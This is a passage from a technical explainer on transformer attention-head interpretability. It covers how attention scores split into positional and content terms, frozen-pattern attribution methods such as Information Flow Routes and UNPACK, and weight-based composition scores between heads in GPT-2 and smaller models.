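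The preference for related tokens comes from the token-token term. For each current token, Kamoda and colleagues scored all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible sources. In L0H7 (head 7 of layer 0, the first layer), the two highest-scoring sources for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". High-scoring sources for "Jackson" included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". L0H1 instead tends to give its highest token-token score to another copy of the current token.

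They also tested whether the pairs with high scores are the ones that often occur together in web text, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. L0H7 averaged 0.88 and L0H1 only 0.40. A duplicate-token head should do badly on this test, since few words consist of the same token twice.

The preference for nearby tokens comes from two positional terms with different shapes. The term that pairs the query bias with the source position rises almost steadily along the text. Because a head can't attend to later tokens, this term always favours the most recent ones. The effect is similar to ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score, except that here the model learned it. The position-position term is wavy but also has high values near the query. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, nearly all the weight fell on nearby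 tokens and the waves almost vanished.

The linear part comes from a constant bias in the head's weights, not from any query-side input, so changing the current token or its position would not remove it. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in their linear layers, so their heads can't produce a linear part this way.

Kamoda and colleagues tested how well position alone predicts real attention by comparing the prediction with average attention from position 500 on web text. The two were similar for L0H7 but differed for L0H1. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the difference to the token-token term. In L0H1, before division by the square root of the head's dimension, that term ranges from about −50 to 100, while the position-position term stays between about −40 and 0.

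To check for terms they had missed, they removed each of the six in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the token-token term or either of the two purely positional terms had a large effect. Removing either of the two mixed pairings had a smaller one, which makes it easier to treat position and tokens separately. But the query bias paired with the source token also had a large effect, and their account of detokenization doesn't rely on that term. In L0H7 this term tends to favour rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between its value and the token's frequency.

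The normalisation also affects the scores. The positional embedding at the first position has an unusually high variance, so the divisor there is large. The first position's score is negative before division, so a large divisor raises it by moving it closer to zero. For example, if two positions both start at −12 and their divisors are 1 and 4, their scores become −12 and −3, which puts the second 9 points higher. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how the first token becomes an attention sink. In longer texts, the rising linear term can lift nearby tokens above it, depending on the head.

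### How cleanly position and content separate

The product formula is exact once the divisors are known. But the divisor at a source position depends on both its token and its position, so $K$ and $C$ are not strictly independent. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates both. The positional part uses a divisor based on a typical token length, and the content part treats each source token as if it stood at the attending position.

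Gibson tested the approximation by rebuilding the attention patterns of six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small on 100 web texts. The rebuilt patterns typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong place. All six heads spread their attention widely, so this result is weak evidence of how well the approximation works for a sharply focused head.

Gibson found three types of kernel across the layer's twelve heads. Some concentrate on nearby tokens, some decay slowly with distance, and some are close to uniform. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the query moves along the text and depend only weakly on the current token, so it makes sense to describe each head in this layer by one kernel.

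The six test heads are unusually easy to summarise because their kernels decay slowly and they depend fairly weakly on content. The denominator in the product formula, $\sum_{j'}K_{j'}C_{j'}$, is the kernel-weighted average of the content factor. It varies less from one passage to the next when the kernel is spread over many tokens. For independent tokens, its variance is proportional to $\sum_j K_j^2$, which is 1/50 for a kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens and 1/2 for one spread evenly over two.

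If the denominator hardly changes, one can measure it once and treat it as a constant. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text", with "the" as the current token in the middle of the context window. Each source token then makes a fixed contribution, scaled by its place in the kernel, and the six heads together compute a weighted sum of the surrounding words.

This simplified model predicts what neurons in the first MLP layer, which reads the heads' output, respond to. One neuron should respond to Commonwealth English, with "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" pushing it up and "color" and "Texas" pushing it down. That neuron had not been active on the calibration text, so the prediction came from the weights. Over 1,000 random web texts, the predicted and true contributions of the six heads to such neurons had a median correlation of 0.95.

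The method works less well when a text has an unusual mix of words. Some of the heads emphasise stop words (very common words such as "the") to varying degrees, so their denominators shift when a text has many more or fewer of them. Programming texts were outliers for two heads. On the Bible, the model systematically underestimated the input to a neuron that detects religious text.

### Position inside the outputs of earlier heads

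After the first layer, the positional embedding is no longer the only carrier of position. A first-layer head writes

$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,(e_j+p_j)$$

An earlier head can copy the positional embedding of an attended token along with the token itself. In a later head's component table, that positional information is counted in the earlier head's row, so the "position" row can be small even when the later head's attention depends heavily on position.

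Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, get around this by ignoring which component wrote what. They run a model on several thousand texts and average the stream at each position, at any layer. The positional part is the average at position $t$ minus the overall average. The context part is the rest of each vector, which includes information about the current token. A score then splits into four terms again, with these parts in place of the two embeddings.

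Song and Zhong applied this to three attention patterns in GPT-2 that belong to the induction mechanism. The position-position term dominated in the head that attends to neighbouring tokens. The context-context term dominated in a head that attends to identical tokens and in another that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. They conclude that induction heads match token information and do not rely on memorised relative positions.

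Position affects an induction head's attention indirectly, through the previous-token head that feeds its keys. A split of the induction head's score counts the previous-token head's output as context, so finding the role of position requires splitting the previous-token head's score too.

The averages also miss positions that depend on the text. The third word of a sentence falls at different positions in different texts, so a signal for "third word of the sentence" mostly averages out and ends up in the context part.

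Even so, the positional part is substantial in GPT-2. Its size relative to the whole stream, once the overall mean is removed, averaged 0.84 across layers on one set of web text. It is also nearly orthogonal to the average context of each text, which helps keep the mixed terms small, although the QK matrix could still connect the two. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the purely positional term was highest at the query's own position for over 80% of positions, which favours recent positions.

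### Models that handle position differently

GPT-2 adds position to the stream once, at the bottom. Elhage and colleagues' small models instead give positional embeddings only to the queries and keys:

$$q_i=W_Q(x_i+p_i),\qquad k_j=W_K(x_j+p_j),\qquad v_j=W_V\,x_j .$$

The four-term expansion now works in every layer, with $x$ in place of $e$, and the positional vector is always a separate input. The values don't contain the positional vector, so no head can copy it. This rules out the version of the induction mechanism in which an earlier head passes along the position of the first "Aunt". Previous-token heads still work, because position can determine where they attend and they move only token information.

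ALiBi and T5 (an older Google model) use no positional vectors. Instead, they add a number to each attention score based on the distance between the two positions. This number is fixed in advance in ALiBi and learned in T5. The softmax of these numbers is the positional kernel. Gibson notes that this is much easier than the GPT-2 case because there is no normalisation to approximate.

*Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) describes a vision model whose attention is designed to factor into a positional term and a semantic term. The paper measures the balance between the two in every head, counting only the most-attended positions that together held 80% of the attention. Most heads used both about equally. A few relied mainly on position or mainly on content, and these were in the early layers.

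Rotary embeddings, which Llama and many other recent language models use, are harder. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, two dimensions at a time, before taking the dot product. Write $R_m$ for the rotation that belongs to a distance of $m$. The score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,R_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Position appears here as a matrix between the two stream vectors. The model never adds a positional vector to the stream, so there is no "position" row. The score is still linear in each stream vector, so it can still be split among components, with a different QK matrix for each distance. But the token embedding's entry now reflects both the token and how far away it is.

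A rotary head also may not have a single positional kernel. Suppose that, in one pair of dimensions, token A's key points the same way as the query and token B's key is at a right angle to it. With no relative rotation, A might score 4 and B 0. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn in the right direction, A scores 0 and B scores 4. The same increase in distance lowers A's score and raises B's, so no single kernel describes the effect of distance on both.

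The effect of rotation depends on which dimensions a head uses. In the standard scheme, the fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token. The slowest pair, in a head with 64 dimensions, turns by only about 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so a head that relies on slow pairs compares content almost regardless of distance. Pythia, a family of models built for research, rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, and position does not affect the rest.

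Gibson points out that a rotary head could in principle act as a duplicate-token head at even positions and an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary look at Pythia didn't rule out similar behavior.

The residual stream can also carry positional information in a model that never adds position embeddings to it. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/100 at the hundredth, so its output varies with position. Song and Zhong found a positional part with a relative size of about 0.3 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings. The positional part in Llama 2 was also less clearly separate from context than in GPT-2. A later head could read this signal, which would affect the score in addition to the rotation's effect.

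## Once the head has chosen where to look, which inputs shape what it writes?

Splitting a head's output among its inputs is easier than splitting an attention score, as long as one takes the attention weights as given.

### Holding the attention pattern fixed

As in the thought experiment with frozen patterns, one records the attention weights in a run and treats them as constants. With $\bar c_{b,j}$ and $\sigma_j$ as before (a component's centred output and the recorded layer-norm divisor), the head's output at position $i$ is

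$$h_i=\sum_j\sum_b A_{ij}\,\frac{W_{OV}\,\bar c_{b,j}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Each term in the sum comes from one component at one source position. The sum is exact for that run, apart from the head's biases. A value bias adds the same vector to every output because the attention weights sum to 1. For a last-layer head in GPT-2 small at the twentieth token of a text, the sum has 20 × 145 = 2,900 terms, compared with 21,025 for a single attention score.

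The query position enters this formula only through $A_{ij}$, so the current token can change how much the head takes from a source position, but not what it takes. Elhage and colleagues found that this produces mistakes in one-layer models. If a head that attends back to "keep" makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This is because attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, whether the current word is "in" or "at".

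### Measuring each term along a direction

In GPT-2 small each term is a vector of 768 numbers. To compare terms, one can choose a direction $d$ and take the dot product of each term with it:

$$d^\top h_i=\sum_j\sum_b A_{ij}\,\frac{d^\top W_{OV}\,\bar c_{b,j}}{\sigma_j}.$$

The results are signed, and they still add up to the total for the head.

At the last position of a prompt, $d$ can be the unembedding vector of a possible next token, divided by the recorded divisor of the final normalisation. The dot product is then the term's direct contribution to that token's logit. Like attention scores, logits have no fixed zero point, so the difference between two tokens' logits is easier to interpret. On the IOI task, the natural direction is the unembedding vector of "Alice" minus that of "Bob". When there is no obvious rival token, Chen and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector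 of the whole vocabulary. All of these choices measure only the direct effect on the prediction and leave out anything that later layers do with the head's output.

A later head can supply the direction instead. Suppose a later head with QK matrix $W'_{QK}$ attends from position $q$ to position $i$. What the earlier head wrote at $i$ adds $x_q^\top W'_{QK}\,h_i$ to the later head's score, up to scaling, so the direction to use is

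$$d=W_{QK}'^{\top}\,x_q .$$

In the "Aunt Sally" example, which uses invented numbers, the previous-token head adds 4 points to the induction head's score at "Sally". Suppose that at "Sally" the previous-token head gives "Aunt" a weight of 0.9 and "Sally" itself 0.1, and that the vectors from these two sources measure 4.4 and 0.4 along the induction head's query direction. Then "Aunt" accounts for 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 of the 4 points. One could then split the 3.96 among the components at "Aunt" to see whether the token embedding or something else supplied it.

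### Large weights on short vectors

The vector a head moves from a source has a length equal to the attention weight times the length of the source's value vector, so a head can attend strongly to a source and move little from it. A source with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a source with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The first source looks nine times as important in an attention plot, but the second contributes more than twice as much.

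The usual fix is to scale each attention weight by the length of its value vector. Elhage and colleagues call the results value-weighted patterns, and Ferrando and colleagues trace the idea to two papers by Kobayashi and co-authors, from 2020 and 2021. In the 2021 paper, Kobayashi and co-authors also noted that layer normalisation becomes a linear step (plus a constant) if its divisor is held fixed.

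One can measure a value vector's length before or after applying the output matrix $W_O$. The length after $W_O$ is closer to what the rest of the model receives, since $W_O$ may stretch some value vectors more than others.

But these lengths don't account for direction. If two sources each supplied a vector of length 0.2 and the vectors pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel and the head would write nothing.

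### Length, share of the output, or push on the task

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure the size of a term, and they can give different answers about which input matters most. The made-up example below uses a residual stream with only two dimensions. An induction head reads three components at "Sally", and their vectors have already been multiplied by the attention weight and the OV matrix. The first dimension raises the score of "Sally" relative to "Aunt" as the next word.

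| Input at "Sally" | Vector | Length | Along the head's output | Towards "Sally" over "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (4, −2) | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| First MLP | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3 |
| An early head | (−4, 3) | 5.0 | 0 | −4 |
| Whole output | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3 |

The first MLP contributes 4.2 of the output's 5 units of length and the token embedding only 0.8, even though the embedding has a longer vector and pushes harder towards "Sally". The early head has the longest vector but contributes none of the output's length.

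The length of a term is an upper limit on how far it can push along any direction of length 1. Lengths ignore cancellation, so the three terms' lengths sum to 13.7 although the output has a length of 5. The terms' projections on the whole output add up to its length, and computing them requires no task. But they measure each term's agreement with what is left after cancellation. The early head scores zero on this measure, yet removing that head would raise the lead of "Sally" over "Aunt" from 3 to 7. Projection on the task direction shows this effect but ignores the second dimension, which some later component may read.

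The task direction is the right choice for measuring how an input affects a known result, but heads far from the output often have no obvious task direction. UNPACK, the tracing procedure of Chen and colleagues, uses the target token's direction for heads that write directly to the prediction. For earlier heads, it projects each source's term onto the attention layer's total output.

Converting signed terms into shares of their total also causes trouble. If two terms contribute 10 and −9, the total is 1, and their shares are 1,000% and −900%. Repeating this layer after layer would inflate the numbers without limit. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which here is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2. The shares become 66% and −59%, which are stable but no longer sum to 100%.

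### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extended the frozen-pattern approach to a whole model. They draw a graph with a node for the residual stream at each token position after every attention layer and every MLP layer. The edges into a node are the vectors that sum to it: what each head brought from each source position, or the MLP's output, together with the previous state of the stream. For a node $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, the score of an edge depends on how close its vector is to the sum:

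$$\text{proximity}(z_k,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_k-y\rVert_1,\;0\big),$$

$$\text{importance}(z_k,y)=\frac{\text{proximity}(z_k,y)}{\sum_l \text{proximity}(z_l,y)} .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The algorithm starts at the top of the stream for one prediction and keeps the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03. It then moves to the nodes those edges come from and repeats. The whole search takes one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by patching them.

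Suppose the three vectors in the table above were the edges into a node. Their sum, (3, 4), has size 7 on this measure. The first MLP's vector is 1 away from the sum, so its proximity is 7 − 1 = 6. The token embedding's vector is 7 away and the early head's is 8 away, so both have a proximity of zero. The MLP therefore gets 100% of the importance, even though the token embedding pushes hardest towards "Sally" and the early head pushes just as hard against it.

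An edge whose vector is twice the sum gets a proximity of zero, even though it points in the same direction as the sum, because it is as far from the sum as the zero vector is. The scores also depend on the coordinate axes, because rotating the residual stream changes sums of absolute values. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

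*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) builds the method into software for exploring models. It shows each head's attention map next to a contribution map made from these scores. The attention weights always sum to 1 at each query position, while the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step, so a head that did little there has a nearly blank contribution map.

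On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that earlier patching work had identified. They also included several heads outside the known circuit that were active on nearly every prompt. Most of these generic heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. Previous-token heads were important on both kinds of prompt.

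Their second test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. The earlier patching study had used sentences with the year ending in "01" as its contrast. The routes for those sentences were much the same as for the originals, but when the year ended in "00", the routes changed and the heads known for this task became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on which contrast a researcher picks. A milder reading is that the contrast defines what patching tests. A head that does the same job for "01" and "32" can still carry different information in the two cases, and patching tests whether that difference matters.

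The importance scores are never negative and don't depend on which token one wants to explain, so they can't distinguish a head that promotes a name from one like L10H7, which lowers a name's score. In a test by Chen and colleagues on GPT-2 small, the missing sign made little difference to finding which tokens matter to a prediction. They set input embeddings to zero one at a time in 300 sentences, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens, and measured the area between the two curves of the target token's probability. Information Flow Routes reached 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK's 0.085 and better than the 0.066 of AttnLRP, a method that passes signed relevance scores backward through the network. A random ranking scored about zero.

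The design of Information Flow Routes was a bigger drawback when Chen and colleagues looked for copying. On prompts with three different names, they compared the credit a name received for predicting itself with the credit it received for predicting one of the others. Information Flow Routes gave 7.2% in both cases, which follows from its design, while UNPACK gave 23.9% and 8.7%. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison has no ground truth, so it can't be used to rank the methods that do register a difference.

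*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, includes Information Flow Routes as a baseline and classes it as non-causal. The method uses the similarity of two vectors in a single run as evidence that one component feeds another, and doesn't test what happens if one of them changes.

### Inputs that change where the head attends

A sum computed with the attention weights frozen includes only the inputs that supply content. It leaves out query-side inputs, and it includes key-side inputs only if the OV matrix also passes on what they wrote.

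In the "Aunt Sally" example, the induction head puts 95.1% of its attention on "Sally". Suppose the token embedding there would raise the logit of "Sally" by 5 points at full attention, and no other input affects that logit. The induction head then adds 0.951 × 5 = 4.8 points. The split assigns all of them to the token embedding and none to the previous-token head, because in the textbook mechanism the induction head's OV matrix does not pass on that head's output. But without the previous-token head's contribution to the key, the attention on "Sally" falls to 26%, and the induction head adds only 1.3 points.

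Elhage and colleagues ran an experiment on a two-layer attention-only model that shows the same gap in practice. They wanted to know how much the model gains when a second-layer head carries forward content that a first-layer head had already moved (they call such a pair a virtual attention head). The procedure keeps the original attention patterns throughout:

1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
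2. Run it again with those patterns, but add zeros to the stream in place of the heads' outputs. Save the outputs. The prediction error now reflects the token embeddings alone.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The error now includes paths through one head.
4. Repeat, which brings in paths through two heads.

The drop in error from one run to the next measures the value of each additional step. Paths through two heads made little difference in this model, even though its induction heads relied entirely on a previous-token head in the first layer to determine where to attend. Every run used attention patterns that the previous-token head had already shaped, so its influence on those patterns never showed up as a change in error.

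Information Flow Routes can include the previous-token head, but for a different reason. Once the node at "Sally" is in the routes, the algorithm measures how much each vector contributes to the residual stream there. It includes the previous-token head if that head contributed enough, whether or not the induction head used its output. The graph then contains the right head but doesn't show that it acts through the keys.

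UNPACK passes credit back through queries, keys and values separately. Chen and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small's induction heads on 100 IOI prompts and ranked the earlier heads that fed their keys, excluding first-layer heads. Previous-token heads appeared in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. UNPACK gives each of the three branches a third of the credit by convention, so it can rank the inputs within a branch but can't measure how much the keys matter compared with the values.

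## Can the weights alone show which earlier heads a head listens to?

Tracing methods such as UNPACK have to run the model on some text, so a ranking of earlier heads from 100 IOI prompts may not hold on other text. The weights, however, are the same for every prompt. An earlier head writes to the residual stream through its OV matrix, and a later head reads from the stream through its QK and OV matrices. Multiplying the two heads' matrices therefore shows how much of what the earlier head might write the later head can read. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act as a direct connection between two layers, however far apart.

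### Three composition scores

Write (1) for the earlier head and (2) for the later one. If the earlier head puts all its attention on a stream vector $x$, it writes $W_{OV}^{(1)}x$. On the later head's key side, $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ then multiplies that vector. The query-side vector stands on the left in $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, so Q-composition needs the transpose of the same matrix, and V-composition uses the later head's OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues reduce each product to one number:

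$$C_K=\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F},\qquad
C_Q=\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)\top}W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F},\qquad
C_V=\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It measures how much a matrix stretches vectors on average, if all input directions are equally likely. The numerator therefore measures the average stretch from applying both matrices in sequence. Dividing by the two factors in the denominator removes the effect of each matrix's size, so doubling either head's weights leaves the score unchanged. The score lies between 0 and 1.

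Three cases with two-dimensional streams show what the number means. The matrix diag(1, 0) keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second.

| Earlier head | Later head | Norm of product | Product of norms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.71 |

The first two rows are as expected. In the third row, both matrices are the identity, so the later head reads everything the earlier head writes, yet the score is only 0.71. With 64 equally strong directions instead of two, a perfect overlap scores $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125.

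The reason is clearer in a formula from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*:

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the later head's squared weight that falls on the $k$-th direction it reads, $q_l$ is the same share for the $l$-th direction the earlier head writes, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. For two 2×2 identity matrices, each share is a half. The two matching pairs of directions contribute a quarter each, so $C^2$ is a half and $C$ is about 0.71. A high score requires both heads to concentrate on the same few directions. But two heads that each use a single direction, 45 degrees apart, also score 0.71, so the score can't distinguish partly aligned directions from matching directions with the weight spread across them.

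### Other definitions

The post *formalizing composition* starts from a definition that counts dimensions. With $A$ for the earlier head's matrix and $B$ for the later one's,

$$C(A,B)=1-\frac{\dim(\operatorname{im}A\cap\ker B)}{\dim(\operatorname{im}A)},$$

where $\operatorname{im}A$ is the space of vectors that $A$ can write and $\ker B$ is the space that $B$ maps to zero. Two identities now score 1. Unfortunately, so does almost every pair of heads in a real model. In GPT-2 small an earlier head writes into 64 dimensions and a later head ignores 704. Since 64 + 704 = 768, two such spaces normally meet only at zero, and the definition can't tell a faint overlap from a strong one.

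The post also describes a proposal by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who keep the numerator of Elhage and colleagues but use a smaller denominator. To compute it, they list each matrix's singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) from largest to smallest, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and take the length of the result. For two identity matrices, the denominator is $\sqrt{1+1}$ and the score is 1. For two copies of diag(2, 1), the score is also 1, while the original score is 0.82. If one copy is replaced by diag(1, 2), the new score falls to 0.69, because the heads use the same directions but give the most weight to different ones.

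The original score rewards concentration on a few directions, and the Turner–Strand score mostly removes that reward. Published results nearly all use the original.

### Why the baseline depends on the width of the stream

Two unrelated heads still get a nonzero score. The squared cosines between any direction in $d$-dimensional space and the $d$ axes sum to 1, so a random direction's squared cosine with any fixed direction averages $1/d$. The formula above makes $C^2$ a weighted average of squared cosines, so, as Wang proves, its expected value under a random rotation of either head is exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values.

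The typical chance score is then about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. A score of 0.05 is 1.4 times chance in the first model and 3.2 times chance in the second. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes, so zero on their diagram is the chance level. Most pairs of heads in their model scored well below chance.

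### The two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues computed the scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The only composition that stood out in their published diagram was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. That first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. Most of the other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so Elhage and colleagues treated them as reading little more than token embeddings.

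The scores led them to a few second-layer heads whose purpose they didn't yet know. They looked at where these heads attended in a paragraph of *Harry Potter* and in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads behaved as induction heads in both. The random sequence is the harder test because knowing which words usually follow one another doesn't help there.

A large K-composition score shows that an induction head can read what the previous-token head writes, but it doesn't show that the reading produces a match between equal tokens. To check this, Elhage and colleagues expanded the path in terms of tokens. With $W_E$ for the matrix of token embeddings, the relevant product is

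$$M=W_E^\top\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,W_E .$$

The entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the amount added to the attention score when the current token is $a$ and the token before the source position is $b$. An induction head needs high entries where $a$ and $b$ are the same.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that $M$ maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself, which roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that match one another. A random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. They also computed eigenvalues for the path from an attended token through the head's OV matrix to the logits, where positive eigenvalues suggest copying. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both measures.

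This check adds information beyond the large K-composition scores that led to these heads being examined. The score uses the Frobenius norm, which ignores sign, so a head that attends less to matching tokens could have the same score as one that attends more to them. A large score therefore doesn't imply that the eigenvalues are positive.

Eigenvalues are still an imperfect summary, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the matrix

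$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its top-left entry means that the first token works against itself. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee matching or copying only on average.

### The correction to the composition diagram

The published diagram was wrong. Elhage and colleagues had written a software library to speed up calculations with these matrices, and it relied on the fact that $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. That lets one work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it fails. Take

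$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is all zeros and has norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. For K-composition, the library should have taken the norm of $W_Q^{(2)\top}W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}$, but it multiplied the same four matrices in a rotated order, such as $W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}W_Q^{(2)\top}$, and took the norm of that.

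The rotated product happens to be useful because it is large when the later head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head moves information into. An induction head fed by a previous-token head should have this property, so the faulty diagram highlighted that pairing and filtered out other kinds of composition.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but the model has more composition than the original text claimed. Mainly, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The induction mechanism still holds, but the claim that composition involved a single first-layer head was wrong.

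Others have since computed the scores in similar models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores between first- and second-layer heads during training. Two first-layer heads become previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads become induction heads. The induction heads' scores with the other first-layer heads drop in the later stages. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) tests another two-layer attention-only model, which has two clear previous-token heads. The strongest induction head had a high K-composition score with only one of them, and many unrelated pairs had moderate scores.

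### Virtual attention heads

Unlike the other two kinds, V-composition joins two movements of information into one longer movement. The result is a virtual attention head with the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. For instance, two previous-token heads in different layers make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

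GPT-2 small has 9,504 virtual heads made from pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 made from chains of three. Even if each V-composition score is small, the virtual heads' combined effect might be large, and looking at the scores one by one would not reveal it.

Elhage and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect in their two-layer model with term importance analysis, the series of reruns with frozen attention patterns described in the previous section. To see how the reruns separate the paths, suppose the token embedding is the single number 1. With attention patterns frozen, the first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.5 and the second-layer head by 0.4. In the original run, the first head writes 0.5, the second reads 1.5 and writes 0.6, and the final stream is 2.1.

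| Run | First head adds | Second head adds | Final stream | Outputs saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | |

The table omits the first run, which only saves the attention patterns. In run 3 the second head reads 1.5 and computes 0.6, but the model still adds the 0.4 saved in run 2. Run 4 adds the 0.6, so the final stream is 0.2 higher than in run 3. This increase is the virtual head's contribution, 0.5 × 0.4.

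In the real model, the prediction loss dropped only slightly from run 3 to run 4, so Elhage and colleagues set V-composition aside. When they split the single-head paths by layer, the second-layer heads appeared to be the ones to study. The library bug did not affect this experiment.

The small drop does not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition, because the frozen patterns include those effects in every run. In the example, the factor of 0.4 already includes them. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

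They also speculated that virtual heads might matter more in larger models. Wang measured composition between every pair of heads in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, and compared it with chance. In each model, V-composition was significantly below chance in at least half the pairs and significantly above it in 21–32%. This makes V-composition the least favoured of the three kinds, although in GPT-2 small a quarter of the pairs are above chance, which still gives more than 2,000 possible virtual heads. It is still unclear why so many pairs fall below chance.

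### Screening a whole model

In larger models, above-chance K-composition scores are common. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% score at least two below. Almost no pairs score that far from chance in a model with random weights, so training clearly arranges the heads relative to one another. But an above-chance score can't single out the inputs that matter to a head if half of all earlier heads have one.

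Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind whose heads are the same number of layers apart. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small. L4H11, a previous-token head, is the highest-ranked source of K-composition for each of the model's five induction heads. Wang used no text to produce the ranking, so this is good evidence that weights can reveal a real connection. The result is less specific than it looks, though, because Yamagiwa and colleagues, using a different measure, found that L4H11 overlaps strongly with the key weights of many later heads.

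Wang also grouped the heads by their connection scores. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Fixing the outputs of the whole group at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's benefit from a repeated sequence of random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so the group evidently included other heads that matter for induction. But the experiment fixed all 30 heads at once, so it can't show whether any particular connection carries information.

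Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that a few strong directions dominate the composition score. Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, compares only the 64-dimensional subspaces that two heads use, regardless of the strength of each direction. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces. In the two-layer model, it was high when either previous-token head was paired with the top induction head and low for all other pairs.

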